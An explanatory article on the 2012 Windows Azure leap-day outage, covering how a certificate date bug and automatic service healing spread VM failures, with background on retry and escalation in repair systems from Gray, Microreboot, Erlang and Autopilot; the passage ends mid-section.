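# The Windows Azure leap-day outage of 2012 and what its repair rules offer AI repair agents

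## How Windows Azure ran its customers' applications in 2012

On 29 February 2012, a mistake in a date calculation stopped new virtual machines (computers defined in software) from starting in Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Automatic repair software treated the failures as hardware faults and moved work to other servers, where the same failure could happen again, until a built-in limit halted the software and brought in Microsoft's engineers. The engineers fixed most of the service within hours, but in seven groups of servers they installed a faulty repair package on every machine at once, which disconnected all the virtual machines there from the network. Microsoft published a root-cause analysis on 9 March 2012. The case is still useful in large part because the analysis is detailed enough to show how an automatic repair and a human repair of the same fault could each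 make it worse.

### Servers, virtual machines and clusters

Customers of a cloud service run their programs on the provider's computers and reach them over the Internet. In *Introducing Windows Azure*, a Microsoft-sponsored guide, Chappell (2010) describes the platform's two core services: Compute, which ran applications, and Storage, which held data.

Compute customers rented virtual machines (VMs) rather than physical servers. Several VMs can run on one server, each with its own operating system and its own share of the server's processors, memory and disk. In 2010 the smallest VM on offer had 768 MB of memory and part of one processor core, and the largest had 14 GB and eight cores.

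An application usually ran in several identical VMs. A load balancer spread incoming requests over them, so losing one VM reduced the application's capacity but did not stop it. Since any request could reach any VM, Chappell advised developers to write lasting data to Storage or a database rather than keep it in the VMs. The platform could then discard a VM and build a replacement without losing anything the customer needed.

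Microsoft grouped the servers into clusters of about 1,000. Each cluster had its own fabric controller, the software that placed VMs on servers, monitored the health of both and triggered repairs. The controller ran in several copies, and if the primary failed, another took over. Customers' applications would keep running even if every copy failed, according to TechTarget's *How Azure actually works, courtesy of Mark Russinovich*, an account of a 2010 talk by one of the platform's lead engineers.

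Microsoft divides the servers into clusters so that an error in one controller harms only the servers under it. Microsoft's *Details of the December 28th, 2012 Windows Azure Storage Disruption* describes a case, ten months after the leap-day outage, in which a fabric controller wrongly reformatted disks in one storage cluster. The damage stayed in that cluster and affected 1.8 per cent of storage accounts. The division does not protect against a mistake in software that Microsoft has already installed in every cluster.

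### The host agent and the guest agent

The fabric controller works through two smaller programs, the host agent and the guest agent. The host agent runs on each physical server, outside the customers' VMs, and carries out the controller's instructions. *Windows Azure Security Overview* (Kaufman and Venkatapathy, 2010) calls it the "fabric agent". Its parts include a network component that manages the VMs' virtual networks. The guest agent runs inside each VM, monitors the customer's program and passes on configuration changes. Microsoft's *Windows Azure Host Updates* explains that the guest agent belongs to the form of the service in which Microsoft also maintains the operating system for the customer.

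The platform trusts the host agent but not the guest agent, because a VM contains the customer's code and an attacker might have taken it over. Even so, the platform judges a VM's health mainly by contact between the two agents. The slides for Russinovich's (2011) workshop talk, *Inside Windows Azure, Microsoft's Cloud OS*, which Microsoft (2016) put online, give the timings. The guest agent sends a signal, or heartbeat, every five seconds. After ten minutes without one, the platform counts the agent as lost. A new VM gets 25 minutes to make its first contact, presumably because it has to load an operating system before the agent can run.

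### From the customer's request to the first healthy report

The slides give a small example, a website front end that runs in two VMs. One of them would have come into service as follows.

1. The customer uploads the program through the Windows Azure portal, together with a configuration file that asks for two VMs.
2. A front-end service passes the request to a fabric controller.
3. The fabric controller looks for two servers with spare capacity in different fault domains. A fault domain is a set of equipment that a single hardware failure could take down, typically one rack.
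4. The chosen server creates the VM with three virtual disks: one for the operating system, one for the customer's program, and one for configuration and temporary files. The host agent starts the VM.
5. The guest agent starts inside the VM. It creates a transfer certificate, connects to the host agent and hands over the public part of the certificate.
6. The host agent uses the certificate to encrypt the application's secrets and sends them into the VM, where the guest agent decrypts and installs them.
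7. The customer's program starts, the guest agent's heartbeats confirm that the VM is healthy, and the load balancer can send it visitors.

### Why the guest agent makes a transfer certificate

Many applications need secrets, such as the private key a website uses to offer encrypted (HTTPS) connections. According to Kaufman and Venkatapathy, customers uploaded such keys separately from their program code, which lowered the risk of exposing them to developers and administrators, and the fabric controller kept them in encrypted storage. When a new VM needed the keys, the controller sent them to the host agent, which passed them to the VM. Microsoft wanted them encrypted at each step.

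The transfer certificate protects secrets on the last step of their journey, from the host agent to the guest agent. The guest agent has a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The guest agent sends the public key to the host agent inside the certificate, a small file that also states the first and last days on which the key is valid, in this case a year apart. Only the guest agent has the private key, so secrets that the host agent encrypts for one VM cannot be read anywhere else.

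A guest agent first creates this certificate, then connects to the host agent. If it cannot create the certificate, it terminates. The VM then receives no secrets and does not enter service, and the host agent receives neither a heartbeat nor an error message. From outside, the VM is hard to tell from one that never started its agent, and the host agent waits 25 minutes before reacting. A new VM therefore could not count as healthy without this certificate, which was meant as a security precaution. The date error of 2012 was in the calculation of the certificate's last valid day.

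### The four occasions for a new certificate

A VM that is already running normally has its certificate and does not need another. Microsoft lists four occasions that call for a new one:

- a customer deploys a new application;
- a customer scales an application out, which means adding VMs to it;
- an application's VMs receive a new version of their operating system;
- the fabric controller recreates the VMs of a failed server on other servers, which Microsoft calls service healing.

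In the first three cases, somebody had decided to make a change and could usually wait a day. Service healing started automatically whenever a server appeared to have failed. The 2011 slides list a short series of remedies, of which service healing was the strongest in normal operation.

| What fails | How the platform detects it | What the fabric controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's program | The guest agent sees that the program has ended | Restarts the program |
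| The VM or its guest agent | The host agent no longer receives heartbeats from the guest agent | Restarts the VM and the program in it |
| The server's own operating system or the host agent | The fabric controller no longer receives heartbeats from the host agent | Tries to recover the server and places its VMs on other servers |
| The server's hardware | The host agent detects the problem and informs the fabric controller | Places the VMs on other servers and marks the server "out for repair" |

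Microsoft often describes the controller as "moving" or "migrating" VMs in the last two cases, which can mislead because nothing that was running on the old server carries over. The controller builds a new VM from the original files, and Kaufman and Venkatapathy warn customers that all three disks return to their initial state. The new VM then goes through the whole start-up sequence, including creating a transfer certificate.

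This works well when a single server dies, because the same software will run on a healthy machine. It cannot help when the start-up software itself is at fault, because repair then runs the same faulty code on a healthy server. Service healing is the only one of the four occasions that failures trigger, so it is the only one that becomes more frequent as failures increase.

### Update domains and staged rollout

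Microsoft also took VMs down for planned updates. It installed new versions of the servers' operating system about once a month and updated the parts of the host agent on their own schedules. To keep applications available during these updates, the fabric controller divided each application's VMs into update domains, groups that it could take down together. An application had five update domains by default, and a customer could ask for up to 20. The controller guaranteed that no planned update would take VMs from two update domains offline at the same time.

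An application with five domains loses a fifth of its capacity at each step of the update, and one with two domains loses half. Microsoft's *Role instance restarts caused by Azure VM operating system upgrades*, a later support page, advises customers to keep that much capacity in reserve. An application with only one VM may go offline during the update.

When customers install a new version of their own application, the controller updates one domain, waits until every VM in it has restarted and reported itself healthy, and then starts on the next. The customer can also order the controller to continue. This is a staged rollout, in which a change goes first to a small part of the system and spreads only if that part stays healthy. If the new version does not start, the update stops in the first domain, and the other four keep serving users with the old version.

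Updates to the servers follow a looser rule. One server may hold VMs from several customers, in different update domains, so the controller has to find sets of servers that it can restart together without breaking its guarantee to any customer. In an example from the 2011 slides, with two applications spread over four servers, putting VMs from the same update domain on the same server lets the controller restart two servers at a time and halves the length of the rollout. The controller gives a VM at most five minutes to shut down and at most fifteen to report that it is healthy again, so that one customer's broken program cannot hold up the update of a whole datacentre indefinitely. The update domains still limit how much of an application goes down at once, but a VM that stays unhealthy delays this kind of rollout without stopping it.

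Staging slows updates. Under these rules, updating the host and guest agents in a single cluster takes many hours, and updating the servers' operating system across a datacentre can take several days. Old and new versions also run side by side until the rollout ends. In *Microsoft Azure Deployment Domains*, a magazine column published in the month of the outage, Fultz (2012) warned that this puts a heavy burden on developers and testers, who have to make sure that the mixture works. He was writing about customers' applications, but the same difficulty applies to Microsoft's own agents, which have to communicate across versions.

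### Running an application and changing it

Customers deployed, updated, stopped and scaled their applications through a set of functions that Microsoft calls service management, using either the portal or a programming interface. Applications that were already running did not depend on these functions, so they would keep serving users while service management was off, just as they would if the fabric controller failed.

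Microsoft could therefore switch off service management in an emergency without affecting existing VMs, but customers would be unable to request new ones or make other changes. Chappell notes that the platform did not add VMs automatically when traffic rose; the customer, or a program the customer had written, had to request them. With service management off, the existing VMs would have to handle any extra traffic.

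### What depended on Compute, and why Storage did not share the fault

Several of Microsoft's own services ran on Compute, so its problems affected them too. The root-cause analysis lists the Access Control Service, which handled sign-in for other applications, and Service Bus, which passed messages between them. It also lists the SQL Azure Portal, where customers managed their databases, and the Data Sync Services, which kept copies of data in step. A customer whose own VMs were healthy could still lose sign-in or messaging if the VMs behind those services went down.

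Storage and the SQL Azure databases stayed up. *Windows Azure Storage*, by Calder, Wang and colleagues, describes separate storage clusters of 10 to 20 racks, with 18 servers in each rack. Much like Compute, Storage relied on a fabric controller to monitor health and to start and stop its software. According to Microsoft, Storage was unaffected because its clusters run without a guest agent. Having separate clusters doesn't explain the difference, since every Compute cluster also had its own controller and all of them ran guest agents with the same date error. Kaufman and Venkatapathy add that storage servers ran only Microsoft's own code, so presumably they hosted no customer's VM that needed secrets and had no transfer certificate to create on 29 February.

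## How automated repair learned to retry and escalate, 1985 to 2011

Restarting a program, restarting a VM and rebuilding a VM on another server are all ways of retrying. By 2012 engineers had good evidence that retrying fixes most software failures. The classic explanation comes from Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, which sold machines that kept working when some of their parts failed.

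### Faults that vanish and faults that return

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, starts from a formula for availability, the share of time in which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. In the typical outage he describes, an operator takes a few minutes to decide on a restart, and the last users are back at work after an hour and a half. One such outage every two weeks gives an availability of 99.6 per cent, which he considers unacceptable for hospitals and steel mills. A designer can raise availability by making failures rarer or by making repairs faster, as automatic retry does.

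Tandem ran programs as process pairs, with a backup on a second processor. The main program checked its own data and stopped as soon as it detected an error. The backup then took over within milliseconds and repeated the interrupted operation.

A program that fails once can succeed when it is run again. Gray explains that reviews, testing and months of use remove most of the bugs that appear every time. The remaining bugs tend to need rare circumstances, such as a brief device fault, a full memory or two colliding operations, and a moment later the circumstances have changed. He calls these transient faults Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because they tend to disappear when people look for them. A Bohrbug, which he compares to Niels Bohr's solid atom, is deterministic and causes a failure on every attempt.

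Gray checked the idea against the error logs of several dozen Tandem systems, looking at the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the backup, a success rate of 99 per cent. He also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of cases. At that rate, a system runs about four times as long between stops as it would without recovery. The two success rates are far apart, Gray's own experiment covered only one program, and he calls the idea a conjecture.

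Gray's larger data set covers more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months. Customers reported 166 failures, probably about half of the true number. Roughly a third came from new products with a recurring problem, where one would expect Bohrbugs. Gray set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate, and sorted the other 107 by cause. He attributes 42 per cent to administration, 25 per cent to software, 18 per cent to hardware and 14 per cent to the environment, mostly power cuts. The figure for administration includes maintenance, which accounts for 25 per cent of the 107 failures. He estimates that there were about 50,000 hardware faults, but fewer than one in a thousand interrupted the service.

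Later designers of repair software built on Gray's distinction. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) describes his report as the only available study of reliability in production systems for a very long time, which is a slight overstatement, since Gray cites earlier ones.

Spare copies alone do not produce the effect. Gray discusses a design in which two processors carry out the same instructions in lockstep. It protects well against a broken processor, but both copies hit any software bug at the same moment and fail in the same way. A retry helps because something in the surroundings has changed since the first attempt. Joe Armstrong, one of the designers of the programming language Erlang, wrote in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (2003) that replication is the answer to hardware errors, but that copying faulty software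 does not help at all.

Repeated failure is evidence that a fault will persist. If a transient fault has a one-in-ten chance of returning on each new attempt, it will cause three more failures in a row once in a thousand cases, whereas a deterministic fault will cause them every time. After several failed retries, it is reasonable to conclude that the fault will persist and to try a stronger repair. The number of failures doesn't show whether the cause is in the hardware, the software or the data.

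A date error fits neither of Gray's types well. Like a Heisenbug, it can go unnoticed through testing and months of use, because only certain dates trigger it. On those dates, it recurs on every retry, as a Bohrbug does.

### Restarting the smallest part first

Even if a restart cures most failures, the designer still has to decide how much to restart. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues studied this at Stanford University in *Microreboot* (2004), using eBid, an auction website written in Java. They built the site from small components that could restart separately, and kept all important data outside them in a database or dedicated store, so a component could restart without losing a customer's bid.

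A program called the recovery manager received reports of failed requests. For each one it added a point to every component on the request's path, and when the points passed a threshold it restarted the suspect. If the failures continued, it restarted progressively larger parts of the system. The researchers measured the average recovery times with 500 simulated customers using the site:

| What restarts | Average recovery time |
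|---|---|
| A single component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| Five components that depend on one another | 0.83 seconds |
| The web front end | 1.03 seconds |
| The whole auction application | 7.70 seconds |
| The Java process and the application server in it | 19.08 seconds |

The next step was to reboot the operating system, and after that the recovery manager notified a human administrator. It also notified the administrator when it detected recurring failures, because it might otherwise have kept rebooting forever.

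To test the ladder, the researchers injected deadlocks (operations that wait for each other forever), endless loops, memory leaks and corrupted data into the system. They had found no systematic study of faults in production systems of this type, so they chose these faults after asking colleagues in industry which were common. The corrupted data was either an empty value, an impossible value, or a value that looked valid but was wrong, such as another user's identity number. To judge whether a repair had worked, they also sent each request to an undamaged copy of the site and compared the answers.

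Of the 26 kinds of fault listed, 19 needed nothing stronger than a restart of components or the web front end. Five of those 19 involved wrong values that looked valid, and although the site resumed service, somebody had to correct the database by hand. Damage to the database tables also needed a separate repair, and a memory leak outside the Java process required a reboot of the operating system. The list contains no error in the program's own start-up code, which would have come back after every restart. The experiment therefore supports restarting for the transient faults that Gray had in mind but leaves Bohrbugs largely untested.

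On average, 78 requests failed during a component restart and 3,917 during a restart of the Java process. Candea and colleagues conclude that false alarms are tolerable when repair does so little damage. About as many requests fail during fifty component restarts as during one process restart, so customers would be no worse off even if 49 of the 50 were unnecessary, a false-alarm rate of 98 per cent. They recommend trying a component restart at the slightest suspicion of failure, before moving work to another machine.

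The argument depends on repairs that are local and use few resources. Moving work meets neither condition because it adds load to the healthy machines. In a test with a cluster of servers, 162 requests failed when the load balancer sent traffic elsewhere during a component restart, compared with the usual 78 when traffic kept going to the recovering server.

### Erlang's limit on restarts

Erlang programs had a simpler rule for when to stop retrying. The language originated at Ericsson, whose documentation, *OTP Design Principles*, describes programs as trees of workers and supervisors. Workers do the computing, and supervisors watch them and restart those that fail. A supervisor may have its own supervisor.

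Fritchie (2003), in *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, told fellow Erlang programmers that a supervisor hardly uses the cause of a failure when deciding whether to restart a worker, though the cause is useful to have in the logs. The supervisor needs only a limit on restarts, so that it does not forever restart a worker that cannot recover.

Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes a restart limit set by two numbers, intensity and period. If more restarts than the intensity allows occur within the period, in seconds, the supervisor shuts down all its workers and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts the whole branch or, if it has reached its own limit, shuts down too. The defaults in the manual reproduced by erldocs are an intensity of 1 and a period of 5, so a second restart within five seconds exceeds the limit.

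A worker that crashes immediately after every start soon exhausts these limits. With the default values, the lowest supervisor starts it twice, a second level of supervisors raises the total to four, and a third raises it to eight. If all eight starts fail within five seconds, the top supervisor gives up and the application stops. This allows several attempts to get past a transient fault while still exposing a deterministic one quickly.

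The rule works less well for slow failures. A worker that crashes every ten seconds never causes two restarts within five seconds, so at the default settings its supervisor will restart it indefinitely. Azure's host agent, which had to wait 25 minutes for each failure, used a plain count of three timeouts in a row.

### Autopilot's watchdogs and repair states

Erlang and Microreboot restart pieces of software. Autopilot, which Microsoft built for its search engine, repaired whole computers in clusters of up to tens of thousands. Isard's 2007 paper, *Autopilot*, describes the first version, parts of which he helped design.

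Small programs called watchdogs look for faults. Each one tests some property of a computer, for instance whether it runs the right operating system or whether its disks report errors, and returns OK, Warning or Error. The results go to the Device Manager, a central program that records the condition of every computer. If any watchdog returns Error, the Device Manager treats the computer as faulty. Application teams can add their own watchdogs. For example, when some computers began to lose track of half their memory until the next reboot, engineers wrote a watchdog to check for this problem.

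The Device Manager keeps each computer in one of three states.

1. A computer that works normally is in the Healthy state.
2. When a watchdog reports an Error, the computer enters the Failure state, and the Device Manager chooses a repair for it.
3. After the repair the computer enters the Probation state, where some errors are normal at first. If it then stays free of errors for long enough, it returns to Healthy. If it stays in Probation too long, it goes back to Failure and receives another repair.

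Autopilot has four possible responses: DoNothing, Reboot, ReImage and Replace. ReImage means reformatting the disks and reinstalling the operating system. The choice depends on the type of error and the computer's recent history. If a computer has one application error after weeks without trouble, Autopilot may choose DoNothing because the fault may be transient. If non-fatal errors recur within a short time, the Device Manager moves from reboots to ReImage and eventually to Replace. A fatal disk error leads straight to Replace.

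Technicians walk through the datacentre every week or two, remove the dead computers and plug in spares, which Autopilot detects and sets up automatically. At this last stage of escalation, people replace hardware but don't have to diagnose anything.

Autopilot treats the whole computer as the unit that fails, so it needs no logic to work out which program is to blame. Isard defends this as a deliberate choice to keep the system simple. But it also means that a bug in software that every computer runs can look like many broken computers.

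Autopilot has a safeguard for new software, a common source of such bugs. Before a rollout starts, the Device Manager puts the affected computers into Probation, so that errors caused by the new version do not count against them. It updates the computers in stages, and if too few return to Healthy in time, it cancels the update and restores the old version everywhere. Changes to settings go through the same procedure. The safeguard does not cover a fault that appears without a rollout, such as a date error in software installed months earlier.

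### The throttle and the "lifeline" to a human

A watchdog cannot order a repair itself. Every decision passes through the Device Manager, so it can limit how many computers are under repair at one time. Isard gives the example of a faulty watchdog that reports an Error for every computer in a cluster. Without a limit, the whole cluster would reboot at once.

The throttle slows such a mistake but does not correct it. A reboot does not fix a false report, so Autopilot would presumably escalate the affected computers to ReImage and then Replace, a few at a time. Isard does not describe a point at which Autopilot stops all repairs and calls for help.

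He also warns that a crude test will mark an overloaded computer as failed because it responds slowly. Removing that computer leaves more work for the others, which then begin to fail the same test, until the whole application is down.

Autopilot records each Warning, which engineers can study after an incident, but the Warning triggers no action or message. Isard writes that the designers could have built a system to alert an operator, but they did not want developers to use warnings as a "lifeline" to a human. A developer who knows that somebody will answer an alert has less reason to design an automatic response.

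One reason to automate repair was to save money. The most efficient services on Autopilot had many thousands of computers for each member of the operations staff, who worked office hours rather than round the clock. The other reason was reliability. According to Isard, human error causes many datacentre failures, and the error is often an attempt to fix an earlier problem. A script at least responds the same way each time. Isard gives no figures, but his claim is consistent with Gray's finding that a quarter of failures came from maintenance. Gray also wanted to reduce human intervention.

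Autopilot did not notify staff of warnings about single computers, but applications could define alerts that combined information from many computers, which Autopilot sent to support staff by email or pager. This seems a sensible division of work, because a person can help most when many machines go wrong together. Its weakness is that staff received no alert about a pattern unless the application's developers had anticipated it.

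Isard reports that no major outage of a customer-facing service had yet been directly attributable to an Autopilot failure. His evidence comes from inside the company. Most of it concerns applications written to survive the sudden loss of any process, as Autopilot's rules required, whereas Azure had to run whatever its customers uploaded.

### Errors in the repair service itself

Experts usually set the rules of such systems by hand. *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (2009) notes that these rules were often not systematically optimised, and proposes computing better ones from records of past repairs. Another Microsoft group, Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues, used such records to check whether the repairs worked at all. Their paper, *Toward Automatic Policy Refinement in Repair Services for Large Distributed Systems*, analysed three months of logs from about 2,000 machines in a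 cloud storage system spread across several sites.

The service had more repair steps than the first version of Autopilot. *Repair-Policy Refinement in Distributed Systems* (Goldszmidt, Budiu and colleagues, 2013), a patent that Microsoft applied for in 2010, describes them. The automatic steps range from doing nothing, through a reboot, to two kinds of reinstallation, one of which destroys the data on the machine. Three tiers of human technicians come next. The service generally starts with the mildest repair and works its way up.

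The researchers measured success with survival analysis, which is used in medicine to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. They estimated the probability that a machine would still be usable a certain time after a repair, and counted the repair as successful if that probability was high enough for long enough. They then trained a statistical model to predict success from the watchdogs' signals. In one example with 185 cases and 42 signals, the model classified 160 cases correctly using only nine of the signals.

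The predictions exposed two mistakes. One was a faulty sensor, which the researchers found after noticing that its signal predicted with a suspiciously high 98 per cent accuracy that a repair would fail. The sensor was reporting faults on healthy machines, so every repair it triggered had nothing to fix and looked like a failure. Three months after engineers fixed the sensor, the same signal predicted that a repair would succeed.

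The other mistake was in the repair instructions for the first tier of technicians. One signal pointed to a problem that should have been easy to fix, but the repairs kept failing. Escalating to a person had not helped because the technicians were following faulty instructions, which the company then corrected.

Neither mistake would have been easy to find by examining one machine, because a technician who sees a computer fail to recover naturally concludes that the computer is in bad shape. The researchers found the errors only by comparing many repairs. According to their slides, two weeks of this work helped improve a service that engineers had spent six months tuning by hand. But the comparison was made after the repairs and needed months of data, so it could not have stopped a fault that spreads within hours.

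### How virtual machines changed the ladder

In *Wheels within Wheels*, a working paper from a seminar on self-repairing systems, Goldszmidt, Malek and colleagues (2009) explain why the original Autopilot policy started with quick, inexpensive repairs and tried each several times before escalating. The service could reboot a computer several times in the time it took to reinstall it, and a reinstallation cost far less than a visit by a technician.

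VMs change this calculation. Reinstalling a VM takes little longer than rebooting it, because many VMs can share the same original files. Moving the VM to another server takes about as long. The working group suggests that when the options differ so little, it may be worth diagnosing more before acting. They add that calling a person is probably a bad idea until the system has determined whether the server running the VM is healthy.

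When a VM fails in a large datacentre, it is reasonable to suspect the server. Vishwanath and Nagappan (2010), in *Characterizing Cloud Computing Hardware Reliability*, point out that with hundreds of thousands of servers, each with several disks and memory modules, hardware failure is the norm, even though any single part will probably last for years. Moving a VM off a suspect server therefore takes little effort and is usually right. The working group advises checking the server first, but this requires a test that can distinguish a broken server from a healthy one whose VM would fail anywhere, and their paper does not propose one.

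## The date error and the spread of the fault, 28 February 2012

Leap day began for Windows Azure at 4:00 PM Pacific Standard Time (PST) on 28 February, because the platform dated its certificates in coordinated universal time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead. From then on, guest agents could not create transfer certificates, so new VMs could not enter service in any cluster. VMs that were already running continued as before.

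Microsoft's engineers identified the cause at 6:38 PM. By then the repair software had taken many healthy servers out of use, and in some clusters it had probably begun to stop working VMs.

### An end date that does not exist

The guest agent set the start of the certificate's validity to midnight UTC of the current day and calculated the end date by adding one to the year. A certificate created on 28 February 2012 was valid until 28 February 2013. One created on 29 February would have needed an end date of 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the guest agent failed to create the certificate.

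Microsoft did not publish the code. In C#, a programming language often used on its platforms, two lines are enough to reproduce the error:

```csharp
DateTime validFrom = DateTime.UtcNow.Date;
DateTime validTo = new DateTime(validFrom.Year + 1, validFrom.Month, validFrom.Day);
```

The second line splits the date into year, month and day, adds one to the year and puts the parts back together. Either of these lines would be a correct replacement:

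```csharp
DateTime validTo = validFrom.AddYears(1);    // 28 February 2013
DateTime validTo = validFrom.AddDays(365);   // 28 February 2013
```

In *It's 2020. Is your code ready for leap day?*, a guide for programmers, Microsoft engineer Johnson-Pint (2020) recommends the built-in function AddYears, which returns 28 February when the 29th does not exist. He also accepts adding 365 days when an approximate year is enough, as with an expiry date.

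He notes that people make the same mistake when someone asks them for the date a year from today. They add one to the year and leave the rest alone. If they then found no 29 February in the calendar, they would settle for the 28th and think no more of it. What a program does depends on the language and the function:

| How the program adds a year | Result on 29 February 2012 |
|---|---|
| C#, building the date from its parts | Error |
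| Python, building the date from its parts | Error |
| JavaScript, changing the year | 1 March 2013 |
| C++ on Windows, changing the year in a system time record | The record holds 29 February 2013. Converting it later causes an error or gives 1 March, depending on the function |
| C#, using AddYears | 28 February 2013 |

If the guest agent's code had rolled the invalid date forward to 1 March, the certificate would have lasted a day too long and probably nobody would have noticed. The outage depended on a function rejecting that date, which is normally good practice.

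Microsoft had seen this kind of error before. Frederickson and Crosby (2008), in *The CEICW Certificate Generator Will Be Out Of The Office*, warned users of Small Business Server 2003 that a set-up program could fail to create certificates on 29 February 2008. The certificates were valid for five years, so they would have expired on the same non-existent date, 29 February 2013. The program would work again on 1 March.

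Test versions of Microsoft's database software had a related problem on leap day in 2008. *SQL Server 2008 CTPs and Leap Day* (2008) told users not to stop or restart the software that day, because it would not start again. Leaving running VMs alone was also the safest course in 2012, but Azure's repair software intervened.

Such errors are hard to find in advance. Johnson-Pint reports that Microsoft researched testing by setting the clock forward and found it workable only for a single isolated machine. In a larger system, wrong clocks cause problems such as expired certificates and failed sign-ins. He suggests writing programs so that a test can supply any date.

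Tools that search code for the error came later. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016) said its author knew of none. Microsoft has since added a warning to its C++ tools, which programmers have to switch on and whose typical case is certificate expiry. GitHub's *Year field changed using an arithmetic operation without checking for leap year* describes a similar check. In GitHub's guide to the C# version, *Unsafe year argument for 'DateTime' constructor*, the corrected example mistakenly subtracts a year from the end date where the faulty one added a year, so a certificate based on it would already have expired.

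### From a silent agent to a "broken" server

The route from the date error to a server's removal was slow. A VM that started at exactly 4:00 PM would have gone through these steps:

1. At 4:00 PM the guest agent starts, fails to create its certificate and terminates.
2. At 4:25 PM the host agent has waited 25 minutes without contact. It resets the VM's operating system and restarts the VM.
3. At 4:50 PM the second attempt times out, and the host agent resets and restarts the VM again.
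4. At 5:15 PM the third attempt times out. The host agent reports to the fabric controller that the server is faulty.
5. The fabric controller puts the server in the Human Investigate state, which means that a person has to examine it. It then recreates the server's VMs on other servers.
6. The guest agents in the recreated VMs also fail to create certificates. After another 75 minutes, the servers that received them enter the Human Investigate state too.

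The retries had no chance of success before the next midnight UTC, 24 hours after the fault began.

The rule that three timeouts mean bad hardware applied only to "clean" VMs, in which no customer's code had yet run. This restriction was sensible, because a customer's program can disable a guest agent even when the server is healthy. The remaining possible causes were Microsoft's own software and the hardware. The designers assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would report an error, so they took silence as a sign of bad hardware.

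The assumption fails for any error that occurs before the guest agent connects to the host agent, as this one did.

Often the server also held older VMs, which were still running and sending heartbeats. This was evidence against a hardware fault, though not proof, since a damaged part of a disk can affect one VM and not others. But the rule that Microsoft describes takes account only of the VM that sent no heartbeats.

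The mistake also did the most harm to the older VMs. Service healing covered every VM assigned to the failed server, including those with valid certificates. The fabric controller recreated them on other servers, where they needed new certificates and could not get them. One customer's new VM could take down other customers' VMs, first on its own server and later on the servers that received the recreated VMs.

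The guest agent had already terminated, the host agent restarted the VM, and the three timeouts took an hour and a quarter. That wait determined how fast the fault could spread and how soon anybody would hear of it. Silicon UK wrongly reports that the guest agent restarts the VM and that three restarts "in quick succession" lead to a diagnosis of faulty hardware.

### The cluster threshold

The fabric controller had one defence against a mistake of this kind. When the number of servers in the Human Investigate state reached a fixed limit, it treated the whole cluster as needing investigation. It then stopped its own software updates and switched off service healing. Microsoft says it designed this to prevent a spreading software bug from taking down an entire cluster.

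The drawback of stopping is that if a server in such a cluster really breaks, its VMs stay down until a person intervenes. The threshold also doesn't repair anything, so VMs that have already failed remain offline.

Microsoft did not publish the threshold's value. A low threshold catches a software fault early, but it may also stop healing when healing is needed. For example, a power failure in one rack can disable many servers at once, and moving their VMs elsewhere is then the right response. The designers presumably wanted a threshold high enough to allow healing after a failure of that size.

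### Clusters that were already being updated

At 4:00 PM Microsoft was installing new versions of the fabric controller, host agent and guest agent in many clusters. The guest agent is part of the operating system image that each VM uses, so installing a new one presumably counted as an operating system update, which requires a new certificate. Many VMs in these clusters needed certificates at the start of leap day.

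The VMs failed together, and their servers entered the Human Investigate state together. Microsoft says the threshold was reached "precisely" 75 minutes after the start, at 5:15 PM, so the first wave of failures was enough to reach it. A VM that the fabric controller recreated at 5:15 PM could not have had its third timeout before 6:30 PM, so spread through service healing cannot have contributed. Accounts in which the fault spreads from server to server until it reaches the limit do not fit these clusters.

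The update procedure's safeguards did little to contain the fault. Update domains limited how many of an application's VMs went down at once, but an update to the servers continued even when VMs stayed unhealthy. If the time limits in Russinovich's slides applied to this rollout, it could have moved on to three more groups of servers between 4:00 PM and 5:15 PM.

Both the old and new versions contained the date error, so comparing them would not have helped either. The new version failed only because installing it made VMs start. An engineer who saw the failures might well have blamed the update and gone back to the old version, which would have failed the same way.

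The update's one benefit was that it made many servers fail at once, which set off critical alarms at 5:15 PM. Without it, the staff might have had to wait for the slower failures elsewhere to accumulate.

### Slower spread in the other clusters

In the clusters without an update, new VMs started mostly when customers ordered them or a server really broke. Microsoft says only that the fault spread through these clusters more slowly.

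An example with invented numbers shows how the fault could spread this way. Suppose five servers in a cluster of 1,000 each start a new VM at 4:00 PM. Whenever a server fails, the fabric controller recreates four of its VMs on four different healthy servers. The cluster threshold is 50.

| Minutes after 4:00 PM | Time (PST) | Servers that newly fail | Total failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5:15 PM | 5 | 5 |
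| 150 | 6:30 PM | 20 | 25 |
| 225 | 7:45 PM | 80 | 105 |
| 300, if there were no threshold | 9:00 PM | 320 | 425 |

Wave *n* has 5 × 4^(*n* − 1) new failures. The waves grow whenever a failed server causes, on average, more than one further server to fail.

At 225 minutes, the number of failed servers passes the threshold of 50, which stops healing and prevents the next wave of 320 failures. At 150 minutes, the situation still looks mild, with 25 of 1,000 servers failed, but another 80 have just received a VM that cannot start. The count of failed servers always lags 75 minutes behind the spread.

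Because the failures come in waves, any threshold from 26 to 105 would trip at the same time as 50. A threshold of 25 would trip one wave earlier and leave 25 servers out of use instead of 105, provided healing stopped at once. If each timeout lasted five minutes instead of 25, the threshold would trip after 45 minutes and alert the staff three hours earlier, but the fault would spread five times as fast, so the same 105 servers would be lost.

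A real cluster would be less regular. Some recreated VMs would land on the same server or on one that was already failing, which would slow the spread. But customers would keep ordering new VMs, giving the fault new places to start. The cluster might also run out of room for the VMs it had to recreate.

Each fabric controller counted only the servers in its own cluster. In this example, forty clusters could have 25 failed servers each at 6:30 PM, a thousand in all, without any cluster reaching its threshold. Microsoft mentions no limit on the total across clusters.

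### Why one server cannot reveal a shared fault

The host agent's diagnosis of a hardware fault was wrong, but it was a reasonable guess from the evidence of a single server. To illustrate with more invented numbers, suppose that in a given 75-minute period, the probability of three timeouts on a particular server is 0.001 from hardware and 0.0001 from a software fault common to all the servers. Hardware is then ten times as likely to be the cause, and a rule that always diagnoses a hardware fault will be right in about ten cases out of eleven.

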